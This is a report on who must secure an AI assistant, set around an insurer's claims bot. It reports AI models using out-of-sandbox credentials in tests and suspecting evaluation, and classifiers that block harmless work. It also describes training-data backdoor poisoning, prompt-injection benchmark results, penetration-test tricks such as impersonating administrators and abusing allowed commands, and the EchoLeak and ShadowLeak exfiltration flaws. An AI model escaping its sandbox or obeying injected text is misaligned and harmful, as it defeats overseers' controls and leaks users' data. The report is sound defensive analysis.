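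A rehearsal can show whether the rest of the table works. Suppose a repair estimate contains hidden text, and the assistant follows it and replaces a policyholder's telephone number with a stranger's. The check that policyholders see only their own claims doesn't help, because the assistant was working on the right claim and had permission to change the number. The insurer is responsible for the rule that allowed the change without confirmation. If the insurer had required confirmation and the harness had skipped it, the firm would be at fault. The developer is responsible for the model's tendency to follow the text, but needs the conversation to reproduce the failure, and that conversation may include the policyholder's medical letters. The table has no row for removing those details and sending the conversation to the developer, so the insurer has to add one and decide who does the work.

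## What the model developer must secure and disclose

In the insurer's table, the developer is accountable for everything in the row that covers the model. That row includes at least six jobs: protecting the weights and the systems that produce them, checking the training data, training the model to resist injected instructions, monitoring the hosted service for abuse, managing versions, and telling customers about known weaknesses. If the model is hosted, no later party can do these jobs for the developer. The software firm that built the assistant can read what the developer publishes, run some tests of its own, and decide how much of the developer's information to believe.

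### Weights and training systems

Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, rate limits or monitoring. The thief can also use the copy to test attacks on the developer's customers. A fraudster looking for a sentence that makes the insurer's assistant disobey its instructions could try many variants in private and put the best one in a repair estimate. The insurer's logs would contain no trace of the attack until the estimate arrived.

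Much of the protection is ordinary security work. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend separation of duties, audit logs, approval procedures and careful management of encryption keys to guard against insiders. They also recommend limiting queries and looking for unusual patterns to counter outsiders who try to reconstruct a hosted model from its answers. Anthropic also defends against illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Only the company running the service sees enough traffic to notice either kind of copying.

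The threat can also come from the model itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers weight security, code reviews and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach) in its account of how the company monitors its internal use of models. Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of the scenarios, or more than 50, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

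In November 2026, HuffPost Greece reported that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January, partly to better protect its weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. It makes sense to do this work before training starts, because usable weights can be stolen as soon as training produces them. But customers cannot judge whether the improvements are sufficient, so they have to rely on the word of the developer or an auditor.

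### Training data and the 250 documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker who planted malicious text on public web pages would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data to poison a model. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems) and the Alan Turing Institute (a British research institute). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (fragments of text) per parameter, so the largest models were trained on about 260 billion tokens. For the two smallest sizes, they also did separate runs with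 half and double the usual amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

The poisoned data was meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. This one was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

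The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, so the extra clean text used to train larger models didn't stop the attack from working.

In further experiments, the researchers resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

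The study undermines the idea that a training set's size protects it from poisoning, but it does not show that anyone can plant a working backdoor in a commercial model with 250 web pages. Its largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the pretraining backdoors produced only gibberish or a change of language. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they call the earlier evidence on that question inconclusive. In their own Pythia runs, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

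Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the defences a developer can use against data poisoning: recording where data came from, removing duplicates, signing datasets, scanning for poison, and keeping private test data that no attacker has seen. If an attack's success depends on the absolute number of poisoned documents, a scanner that catches a high percentage of them may still miss enough for the attack to work. If an attacker plants 10,000 documents and the scanner finds 97 per cent of them, the remaining 300 are more than the number that worked in the experiment.

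An attacker could plausibly plant that many. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, which would come to about 0.27 per cent of one representative training set. They also point out that an attacker might infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply developers' fine-tuning data, though researchers have studied this route less. A developer can vet its contractors and check what they deliver, but its customers usually don't know who the contractors are.

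### Why a buyer could hardly find the tampering

Attackers design a backdoor so that the model still passes tests. The poisoned models that Souly and colleagues trained behaved normally on ordinary inputs, and usually also on inputs containing a phrase similar to the trigger. The poisoned fine-tuned models scored about as well on standard benchmarks as unpoisoned ones. An integrator that compared two suppliers' models on accuracy, politeness and refusals would have no reason to suspect the poisoned one.

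The integrator has almost no chance of guessing the trigger. If it consists of three words in a fixed order from a vocabulary of 20,000, trying all 8 trillion possibilities would take about 22,000 years at a million tests a day. The integrator would also have to recognise the bad behaviour when it appeared, which is easy if the output is gibberish but harder if it is a slightly too generous damage estimate.

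The developer can search the training data and examine the weights for backdoors. Methods for finding backdoors in a finished model exist, but Souly and colleagues still list detection among the areas that need more research. A buyer of a hosted model has neither the data nor the weights. It can ask how the developer traced and scanned the data, and it can limit what the model can do in case there is a backdoor. For this risk, the evidence column of the insurer's table can contain only the developer's account of its own work.

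### Resistance to prompt injection

Buyers can test for prompt injection themselves, and developers publish some figures. Anthropic has outside testers attack its systems and publishes results in system cards, the documents that accompany each release.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces Claude Opus 5's results on IPI, a general prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 2.0 per cent of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5 and 5.5 per cent for the earlier Opus 4.8. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0 per cent of the time, barely below the 20.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Among models from developers other than Anthropic, Meta's Muse Spark did best, at 16.5 per cent.

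Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate on Gray Swan's benchmark is therefore probably below 20 per cent, but an integrator can't tell from OpenAI's description whether it is closer to 15 per cent or 1 per cent.

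Results with and without safeguards are easiest to compare in two older Anthropic releases, whose system cards VentureBeat covered in some detail. These safeguards are protections added around the model, separate from its training.

| Model | What the attacker targeted | Attempts allowed | Safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent in a constrained coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
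| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent using a graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent using a graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent using a graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding agent, with an attack tool that adapts | 1 | Off | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding agent, with an attack tool that adapts | 1 | On | 2.09% |

These models are out of date, and current attack success rates are much lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios, although a small test can miss attacks that rarely succeed. The older figures still show how much a result depends on the test.

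### What an integrator can infer from these numbers

An integrator can compare models that faced the same attacks under the same conditions. Opus 5 is very likely more resistant than Opus 4.8. The gap between 2.0 and 20.0 per cent is large enough to influence a choice of supplier, but it calls for a little caution because Anthropic published this comparison with a competitor and nobody independently verifies such tests. Anthropic proposes that standards bodies such as NIST maintain shared benchmarks, which would help.

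Comparing numbers from different tests is riskier. In the table, the older Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment, while the newer Opus 4.8 failed on 7.03 per cent of single attempts. The model may have got worse or the attack may have got stronger, and the two rates alone aren't enough to tell which. Opus 4.8 failed 0.5 per cent of the time on Gray Swan's general benchmark and 14 times as often against the adaptive attack on a coding agent, so an integrator looking for a single injection rate could pick either number.

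The integrator also cannot assume that it gets the protections the developer tested. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, its chat service, than through the API without a system prompt, because the service adds safety instructions. That finding concerns harmful requests rather than injection, but it gives integrators reason to ask any developer which of the safeguards behind the published rate also apply to API traffic.

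None of the published tests closely resembles the insurer's assistant, which reads repair estimates and changes contact details. Gray Swan's general benchmark is the nearest. If its 2.0 per cent figure applied to the assistant, and 1,000 fraudsters each made 15 attempts, about 20 of the fraudsters would succeed. The damage would depend on what the assistant is allowed to do without confirmation. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* similarly concludes that OpenAI's model became more resistant to direct injection, but that the results for indirect injection leave an agent's security dependent on the permissions and controls around it.

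### Watching for abuse without knowing the business

A developer that hosts its model sees requests from all its customers. If the same injected sentence appears in the traffic of an insurer, a bank and a travel agency, only the developer can see that the three cases are linked. It can then block the sentence for everyone and suspend the accounts behind it.

Anthropic also uses classifiers, smaller programs that sort requests into allowed and forbidden kinds. In Claude Fable, its most capable widely available model, they block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. They also block some harmless work. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a wide safety margin and expected this. After adjustments, Fable 5.2 produced about 55 per cent fewer blocks in early testing, and Anthropic claims the safeguards are as robust as before, according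 to Help Net Security.

False alarms are hard to avoid because the text of a request often doesn't reveal whether it is legitimate. A consultant hired to break into a company's network may type the same words as a criminal. Anthropic addresses this by checking who is asking. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but that Mythos has looser safeguards and is open to organisations that apply through a verification programme.

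A developer that verifies its customers knows who they are, but not whether a particular action is right. Suppose the insurer's assistant makes a tool call to replace a policyholder's telephone number. The policyholder may have asked for the change, a hidden instruction may have caused it, or her estranged husband may have logged in with her password. The developer may see an ordinary change of number in all three cases, but the insurer can call the old number to check whether the policyholder asked for it.

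Anthropic gives a milder example. An agent submits receipts from a business trip, and the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit. The agent has no information about the limit or any other rules until somebody lets it read the company's expense policy. Anthropic trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations, and reports that Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. This is useful training for a developer to provide, but it works only if the model detects the ambiguity and the harness passes its question to someone who knows the answer.

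### Versions and known weaknesses

A test result applies to a particular version, so customers need to know which version they are using, and the product name may not identify it. Help Net Security reports that when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.2, Anthropic answers with Opus 4.8 if the subject is cybersecurity and with Opus 5 if it is biology. Three models can therefore answer requests sent to Fable 5.2, and on Gray Swan's benchmark Opus 4.8 was nearly three times as easy to attack as Opus 5. Conversely, Fable and Mythos are two names for one model.

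Developers also change safeguards separately from the weights. An integrator that tested its application with a strict classifier may see different behaviour after the developer loosens that classifier. A useful version record therefore identifies both the model and the safeguards, and shows which model produced each answer. Without notice, an integrator may learn of an update only when a customer complains, so developers should announce changes in advance and keep the old version running long enough for integrators to repeat their tests.

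The developer is usually the first to know about a model's weaknesses, and some of its disclosures are unflattering. Anthropic reports in the summary of its Opus 5.5 system card that, when tested as an agent without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. An integrator planning a public coding agent could respond by, for example, adding its own filter.

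Developers should also disclose any doubts about how reliable the tests are. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, examined the underlying model before release, but a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently for them too.

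A system card describes the model on the day of release. The insurer also needs to be told directly about weaknesses found later, because its security chief is unlikely to reread a 200-page document. A helpful notice would state which versions the weakness affects, under what conditions it appears, what the customer can do in the meantime, and when the developer expects to fix it. The notice can leave out the exact text of a working attack.

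### Hosted models and open weights

If the software firm replaces the hosted model with open weights that it runs on rented machines, it takes on some of the developer's duties. Others stay with the developer, and a few are no longer anyone's responsibility.

| Duty | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the training data | Developer | Developer, before release; the downloader can't repeat it |
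| Protecting the weights | Developer guards them against theft | Secrecy no longer matters; the downloader checks that its copy is genuine and guards it against tampering |
| Training against injection | Developer | Developer, before release; the downloader can add training |
| Filters and abuse monitoring | Developer, across all customers | Downloader, for its own users only |
| Patching | Developer updates the service | Developer may publish a new version; each downloader has to install it |
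| Disclosing weaknesses | Developer, to known customers | Developer, in public, since it may not know who has copies |

Patching is affected most, because the developer can no longer add a stopgap filter, and the old copies keep working even after it publishes a corrected version and a warning. If the firm has built its own changes on the old weights, it has to repeat them on the new ones, so it may well delay the update.

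When anyone can download a model's weights, abuse monitoring is limited to what each downloader can see. A firm running the model can watch its own users, but it can't tell that a similar attack struck another company last week. Someone who downloads the weights to misuse them won't monitor their own use, and can study the model for as long as they like, just as someone who stole the weights could.

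The downloader also has to handle the files safely. Attackers may tamper with the weights or hide harmful code in the software that loads them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend using signed files, scanning the accompanying software, and loading the model in a sandbox. A valid signature proves that the file came from the developer, but not that the training data was clean.

Open weights have security advantages too. The firm decides when the model changes, so an unexpected update can't invalidate its tests. The insurer doesn't have to send its medical letters to the developer. Researchers can examine the weights for backdoors, which they can't do with a closed model. A firm with a capable security team may reasonably prefer open weights, but the dental practice with its appointment assistant would take on duties it has no staff to perform.

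### Safeguards after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang cite 2023 work by Qi and colleagues on this effect, and list its consequences as weaker safety behaviour, hidden triggers and gradual drift from policy. If a firm fine-tunes a model on thousands of polite, helpful claims conversations, the model might also become more likely to help with requests it used to refuse.

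Separating the safeguards in a model's weights from those around the model helps determine who is responsible for them. Refusals learned in training are in the weights, so fine-tuning can weaken them. A classifier that screens requests is a separate program, so it still works after fine-tuning as long as someone runs it. Anyone who downloads open weights has to run their own classifier.

The party that fine-tunes an open-weight model should be responsible for the result. It chose the data, can compare the model before and after, and can go back to the original. The developer can do none of this and probably doesn't know the model was changed. The developer's published refusal rates no longer apply, so the fine-tuner has to measure them again. If the fine-tuner passes the model on, it becomes a developer to the next party and owes that party the same disclosures. Under the EU AI Act, the change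 may also make the fine-tuner a provider.

Responsibility is less clear in hosted fine-tuning, because the customer supplies the examples while the developer runs the training. Souly and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning interface, even though OpenAI controlled the servers, and the number of poisoned examples again determined whether the attack succeeded. The table therefore needs two rows for this arrangement. The customer is accountable for the examples it chose and for testing the tuned model in its application. The developer is accountable for screening uploads, running its standard safety tests on the tuned model, and warning customers which safeguards tuning tends to weaken. Neither can do the other's part well, because the developer doesn't know what the insurer's application requires and the insurer has no access to the developer's test suite.

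### Should developers carry more?

There is a good argument that developers should make their models more resistant to injection, because doing so protects every customer at once. Otherwise, a thousand integrators would each have to build a workaround, and many of them are small and have no specialist in the subject. The injection results also suggest that developers have a real choice about how resistant their models are. If one company's model fails 2 per cent of the time and another's fails 20 per cent on the same benchmark, the second company cannot plausibly claim that it could have done no more.

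The argument against making the developer answer for every outcome is that the harm from a failure depends on context. An injected sentence can do far more harm in an assistant with tools than in a bare chatbot. Anthropic's results also support this argument, since the rate of successful attacks on Opus 4.6 rose from zero in a constrained coding environment to 78.6 per cent in a graphical interface. A developer responsible for every outcome would probably block anything doubtful, including requests from legitimate customers.

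The two positions concern different parts of the expected loss from an attack, which is roughly the chance that the attack succeeds multiplied by the damage it does. The developer has most influence over the chance, and the integrator and operator over the damage. If the developer halves the success rate, the insurer's expected loss from altered telephone numbers halves. If the insurer confirms every change by ringing the old number, it avoids most of the loss whatever the model does, though the service becomes less convenient.

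In line with this division, a commentary in SC Media proposes holding developers responsible for known and foreseeable failures that they chose not to address, and deployers responsible for decisions such as giving an agent unrestricted write access to a database. A rule that demanded perfection would stop every release, because no one can make a model jailbreak-proof. The proposed standard seems about right for hosted models, though it depends on disclosure. If developers are responsible only for what they knew, they have a reason not to look for failures, so their duty has to include a reasonable amount of testing.

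For open weights, the commentary concludes that accountability shifts more heavily to whoever deploys or operates the model, because the developer's control ends at publication. That is true of what happens afterwards, but a developer that cannot recall a model has more reason to find its flaws before release, and whoever downloads it cannot check the training data. The case for demanding more of developers is therefore strongest in the weeks before they publish the weights.

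## What the application builder must secure

The software firm that builds the insurer's assistant cannot make the model immune to injected instructions, but its choices about what the assistant may read, what it may do and whose authority it acts with largely determine how much damage a successful injection can do. An instruction hidden in a repair estimate never reaches an assistant that reads only published policy documents. But if an assistant running on the same model opens claims through an account that can read the whole archive, and can also contact any web address, the same instruction could make it leak every file.

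Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advise companies not to build any single component that combines access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to communicate with the outside world. Their guidance is covered in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. The insurer's assistant has to read confidential medical letters and repair estimates written by strangers, so the firm has the most room to limit outside communication.

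### Why a system prompt is not an access control

The easiest restriction to add is a sentence in the system prompt, such as "show policyholders only their own claims". The model will usually follow it, but a cleverly worded repair estimate can override it because the model receives both in the same stream of text. An access control in ordinary software compares the user's identity with a list of permissions, so the wording of a request doesn't affect the result.

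NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes six months of attacks on AI agents by the company's security testers. The defence they met most often was a system prompt telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model judging the inputs or outputs. They often got past it by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the agent. They also increased their demands gradually, or hid a harmful step inside routine work such as installing a software package. The same tricks can work on a judging model, which also can't block every installation because a coding agent needs to install packages.

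NVIDIA found four recurring failures in the agents it exploited: no control over who could use the agent, tools that could run arbitrary code, no limits on outbound connections, and secrets in readable form. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested or how many had each failure, so the list shows what to check but not how common each failure is. Most of the agents worked through chat, though NVIDIA expects the patterns to apply more widely. NVIDIA also makes one of the sandboxes it recommends.

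A system prompt is still worth writing because it prevents accidents and keeps the assistant on its subject. To find out what protects the data, the firm can imagine deleting the prompt. An attacker who overrides the prompt can reach anything the assistant could then read or change.

### Reading with the user's own permissions

Rittenhouse and Johnson want companies to apply the user's permissions during retrieval, before any text reaches the model. If a person can't open a record through the normal application, an agent working for that person shouldn't be able to open it either.

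In the insurer's case, the assistant logs in to the claims database under its own account, so the logs show which requests came from it. It also passes on the policyholder's verified identity, and the database returns only the records that both the assistant and the policyholder may open. The model never receives the neighbour's medical letter, so no injected sentence can make it reveal the letter. Filtering the finished answer is less reliable because the model could paraphrase or encode the letter's contents.

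The most common weakness NVIDIA's testers found in agents was a lack of access control. Several agents held the credentials of individual users but answered anyone on the internal network. A junior employee could therefore use a colleague's permissions by sending requests to that colleague's agent.

The firm can check for this failure by having two people with different permissions ask the same question. If both get the same confidential answer, the assistant is using its own permissions rather than theirs. A database log that shows the assistant's account but not the person behind each request is another warning sign.

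The control blocks answers to some useful questions. A policyholder who asks whether other customers have complained about a garage won't get an answer from the archive, even a harmless one. The firm also can't save time by reusing one person's search results for another. And the control protects little when the user has broad permissions. A claims handler may be able to open thousands of files, so an injection during the handler's session could reach them too.

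### Fewer tools and a check on each call

A general tool, such as a command line or a free-form database query, saves the integrator from building a separate function for every task, but it also gives an attacker the same wide choice of actions. NVIDIA treats arbitrary code execution as the most serious risk in an agent that others can reach, and advises integrators to avoid command-line tools wherever possible. Even a tool that only writes files can let an attacker execute code if another program later runs one of those files.

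The insurer's assistant needs only a few narrow functions, such as "read this claim" and "change this telephone number", but the firm has to build and maintain each one, and the assistant can't help with a task nobody foresaw. To check whether the tools are too broad, the firm can list each one alongside the task that needs it, and it should remove any tool that has no task.

A separate program should then check each tool call before it runs. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend refusing every call unless a rule permits it, and consider this the most important design pattern for agent security. For example, the program might allow a change of phone number only if the claim belongs to the logged-in policyholder. This works even after the model has accepted an attacker's instruction. A tester can send a forbidden call directly to the harness, bypassing the model, and if the harness runs it, the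 check is missing. Someone has to write and update the rules, and legitimate requests that nobody anticipated will fail.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) found that poorly designed rules give little protection. In 2025 its authors, from IBM Research, carried out two tests on proprietary products, one of them on an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub and proposes fixes. The assistant's developers had permitted a list of commands that it often used in benchmark tests, and had banned some dangerous options. But a few of the permitted commands could start other programs, and the testers used them to run whatever they liked on the assistant's servers.

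The filter matched text patterns, but the danger came from what the commands did. Rules are much easier to write for a function that accepts only a claim number and a telephone number than for a command language with thousands of combinations.

If an agent needs to run code, checking the calls isn't enough. NVIDIA recommends operating system controls because the application can't monitor what happens after a call starts another process. These controls apply to every process in the sandbox, however it starts. An agent in a strict sandbox will sometimes fail at legitimate tasks because nobody thought to allow a file or service it needs.

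The GitHub assistant's servers had no such barrier. The testers could connect from inside them to their own machine and read cloud storage containing copies of other customers' code. Monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service. The development team had relied on the infrastructure because it had hosted ordinary applications before.

### Outbound connections and secrets

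An attacker who has made an agent read confidential data still needs a way to get it out. NVIDIA recommends blocking all outbound connections except to the addresses the agent's tasks require, and enforcing the block where the agent can't alter it. When such limits were in place, NVIDIA's testers had to work through the agent's chat, which made their attacks slower and less reliable.

An agent's answer can leak data if it contains a link to an outside site or an image from one, because the address can include stolen data. Amazon fixed such a leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). This fix is effective, but it also removes links users want, such as those to an answer's sources. Blocking open web access has drawbacks too, since the agent can't look up a new supplier and someone must approve every new connection. To check whether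 outside connections are blocked, a tester can ask the agent to contact an outside address that the tester controls and see whether the request arrives.

A block on outbound requests has to be on the machine that sends them, which may not belong to the customer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses ShadowLeak, a flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it had access to a user's Gmail account. A crafted email could make the agent find sensitive messages and send them to an attacker's address. The request left from the provider's servers, so a customer monitoring its own computers and network might not have seen it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. There is no public evidence that anyone used it against real victims.

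Secrets such as passwords and access keys need separate protection, because an attacker who obtains one may no longer need the agent. An agent that can execute commands can read environment variables, the in-memory settings where conventional advice says to put secrets so that they don't end up on disk. That advice is reasonable while only the company's own code runs there. NVIDIA's testers found access tokens in code repositories, command histories and configuration files. Even where they couldn't send data out over the network, they could often get the agent to reveal credentials in conversation.

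A safer arrangement is to keep the keys in a separate secrets manager and have the harness add a key to a tool call after the model has written the call, so the model never sees the key. Each key should work only for that task and expire quickly. The firm then has another service to run, and a long task may fail if its key expires halfway through. To test the arrangement, the firm can plant a dummy key wherever it would normally keep a real one and see whether a tester can get the agent to repeat it.

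### Approval for acts that can't be undone

Some harmful calls, such as an injected request to change the logged-in policyholder's telephone number, will satisfy every rule. Rittenhouse and Johnson therefore send high-impact actions to a person, regardless of the model's confidence, and let low-impact ones proceed.

When a policyholder asks to change their phone number, the insurer can call the old number to confirm the request. If the assistant handles 300 changes a week and each call takes four minutes, this takes 20 hours of staff time a week, and some policyholders will have lost the old phone. Asking for approval too often leads people to approve by reflex, as AWS warned. A missing approval appears in the logs as an irreversible action with no approver's name beside it. Approvals that follow every request within a second or two are hardly better, because they are probably given by reflex.

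The person approving an action also has to see what it will do. The GitHub assistant started work when a developer tagged a bug report, and its makers told the IBM testers that anyone who did so was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But the testers could hide instructions in the report that the model received and the developer could not see, so a developer could tag a harmless-looking report without knowing everything the assistant was being told to do.

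Eykholt and colleagues tested user approval given before the assistant had decided what to do, and concluded that user approval isn't a reliable security boundary. That is true of the approval they tested, but approval of a specific action is stronger, provided the harness rather than the model writes the request. A request such as "Replace the number ending 42 with the number ending 97" leaves an attacker much less room to mislead the user than a summary in the model's own words.

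### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim told Microsoft about a flaw they named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which let an outsider steal data by sending an employee an email. The employee didn't have to click on anything.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, its search retrieved the email along with internal documents. The model followed the instructions in the email and put confidential information into a web address in its answer. Displaying the answer automatically fetched that address, which sent the information to the attacker.

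Three of Microsoft's safeguards failed. A classifier meant to catch prompt injections missed the email because it read like an ordinary request to a colleague. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers did not catch some link formats. The page could load images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service fetched outside addresses on request.

EchoLeak was a failure of the boundary between text from outside the organisation and data inside it. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), Aim's own account, calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that an untrusted source directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent. User permissions did not fail, because Copilot could read only what the employee could, and the employee was entitled to see the stolen information.

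Only Microsoft could fix most of this. According to Ravia, Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and OpenAI could have trained the model to better resist such emails. But Microsoft had chosen to combine strangers' emails with internal files, and it controlled the link filter and the list of approved sites. Microsoft began repairs by April and finished them on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure on 11 June. It reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

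Customers could do very little to protect themselves. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Restricting which files employees could open, or leaving Copilot off, would have reduced a company's exposure, but for about four months after Aim's report, customers didn't know they had a reason to do either.

Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's patches added options to exclude outside communications from some of Copilot's work, though Copilot then ignores some relevant messages. They also recommend labelling outside text and telling the model not to obey it. The labels are worth having, but they rely on the model ignoring instructions in that text, which Copilot's model failed to do. Keeping strangers' emails out of any request that also draws on confidential files would be a firmer barrier, but an assistant that can't compare a customer's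 email with the contract is much less useful.

Other leaks from Copilot suggest that fixing one leak doesn't remove the underlying risk. *Trust No AI* describes a flaw, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, that let a phishing email make Copilot put inbox data into a link for the user to click. In June 2026, The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reported another one-click attack, which the security company Varonis found and named SearchLeak. Microsoft patched a further flaw that Varonis found in August 2026, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

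Willison (2025), commenting on Aim's findings, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, and counts about a dozen products with similar leaks. Copilot is meant to combine private data with incoming messages, so Microsoft can do most about the ways data can leave. It has to find all of them, because an attacker can use any that it misses.

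### Why EchoLeak has two severity scores

Security teams rate the severity of flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, or "critical", while NIST, which maintains the US National Vulnerability Database, gave it 7.5, or "high".

The record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, includes both calculations. In both, the attack works over a network, is easy to carry out, needs no account or user action, and can expose highly confidential data. The calculations differ on two entries.

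| Entry | Microsoft | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Effect on integrity (whether the attacker can alter data) | Low | None |
| Exploitability subscore | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Impact subscore | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Final score | 9.3 | 7.5 |

When the scope is unchanged, CVSS adds the two subscores, so NIST's score is 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5. When the scope is changed, CVSS multiplies the sum by 1.08 and rounds up, so Microsoft's score is 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3. The scope also affects the impact subscore. If NIST had rated the scope as changed and kept its other ratings, its score would have been 8.6, so scope accounts for 1.1 points of the 1.8-point difference and integrity for the other 0.7.

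*Scope*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, defines scope as unchanged if an attack affects only resources managed by the same authority, and as changed if it reaches resources beyond the privileges intended for the faulty component. This definition is hard to apply to Copilot because Copilot works with the privileges of whoever is using it. Microsoft presumably treated Copilot and the mail and files it searched as separate components, whereas NIST treated them as one.

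The record doesn't explain either choice, but NIST has published its reason for a similar decision. In *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HCL Software as of 07/28/2022* (2022), NIST rejected another supplier's claim of a changed scope because nobody had identified a security boundary that the attack crossed. NIST may have applied the same rule to EchoLeak, whose one-sentence official description names no boundary either. Microsoft knew how Copilot worked internally, and its score describes the attack better, since a stranger's email reached files that the stranger had no right to see.

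Suppliers sometimes score a flaw lower than the NVD does. Microsoft gave SearchLeak a CVSS score of 6.5 and the NVD gave it 7.5, although according to The Next Web, Microsoft also rated it critical under its own severity system. A company that uses only the CVSS score to decide how quickly to react could treat the same flaw differently depending on which database it reads. Neither score measures how many confidential files the company's employees can open through Copilot, which matters more to how much it could lose.

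### Ordinary flaws in the code around the model

Integrators who concentrate on prompt injection may neglect ordinary software security. *Security in the Wild* (Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu) examined 50 security advisories published on GitHub up to June 2025. It started from 89 popular open-source applications built around an LLM, which accounted for 21 of the advisories, and added three frameworks that run models on local machines, which accounted for the other 29.

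The most frequent flaw in the applications was server-side request forgery (six advisories), in which an attacker makes the application's server contact an address the attacker chooses. It often arises when an assistant fetches a web page to add to the model's input. A strict list of permitted outbound addresses would limit the damage. Another five advisories concerned stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker saves a script that later runs in someone else's browser. Flaws in the frameworks mainly led to crashes and overload (ten advisories) and remote code execution (seven).

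Gomez-Rangel and colleagues classed only three of the application flaws as specific to LLMs, because those flaws exposed a model service's token, an API key or other people's chats. All three resulted from missing access checks, a problem that can occur in any web application.

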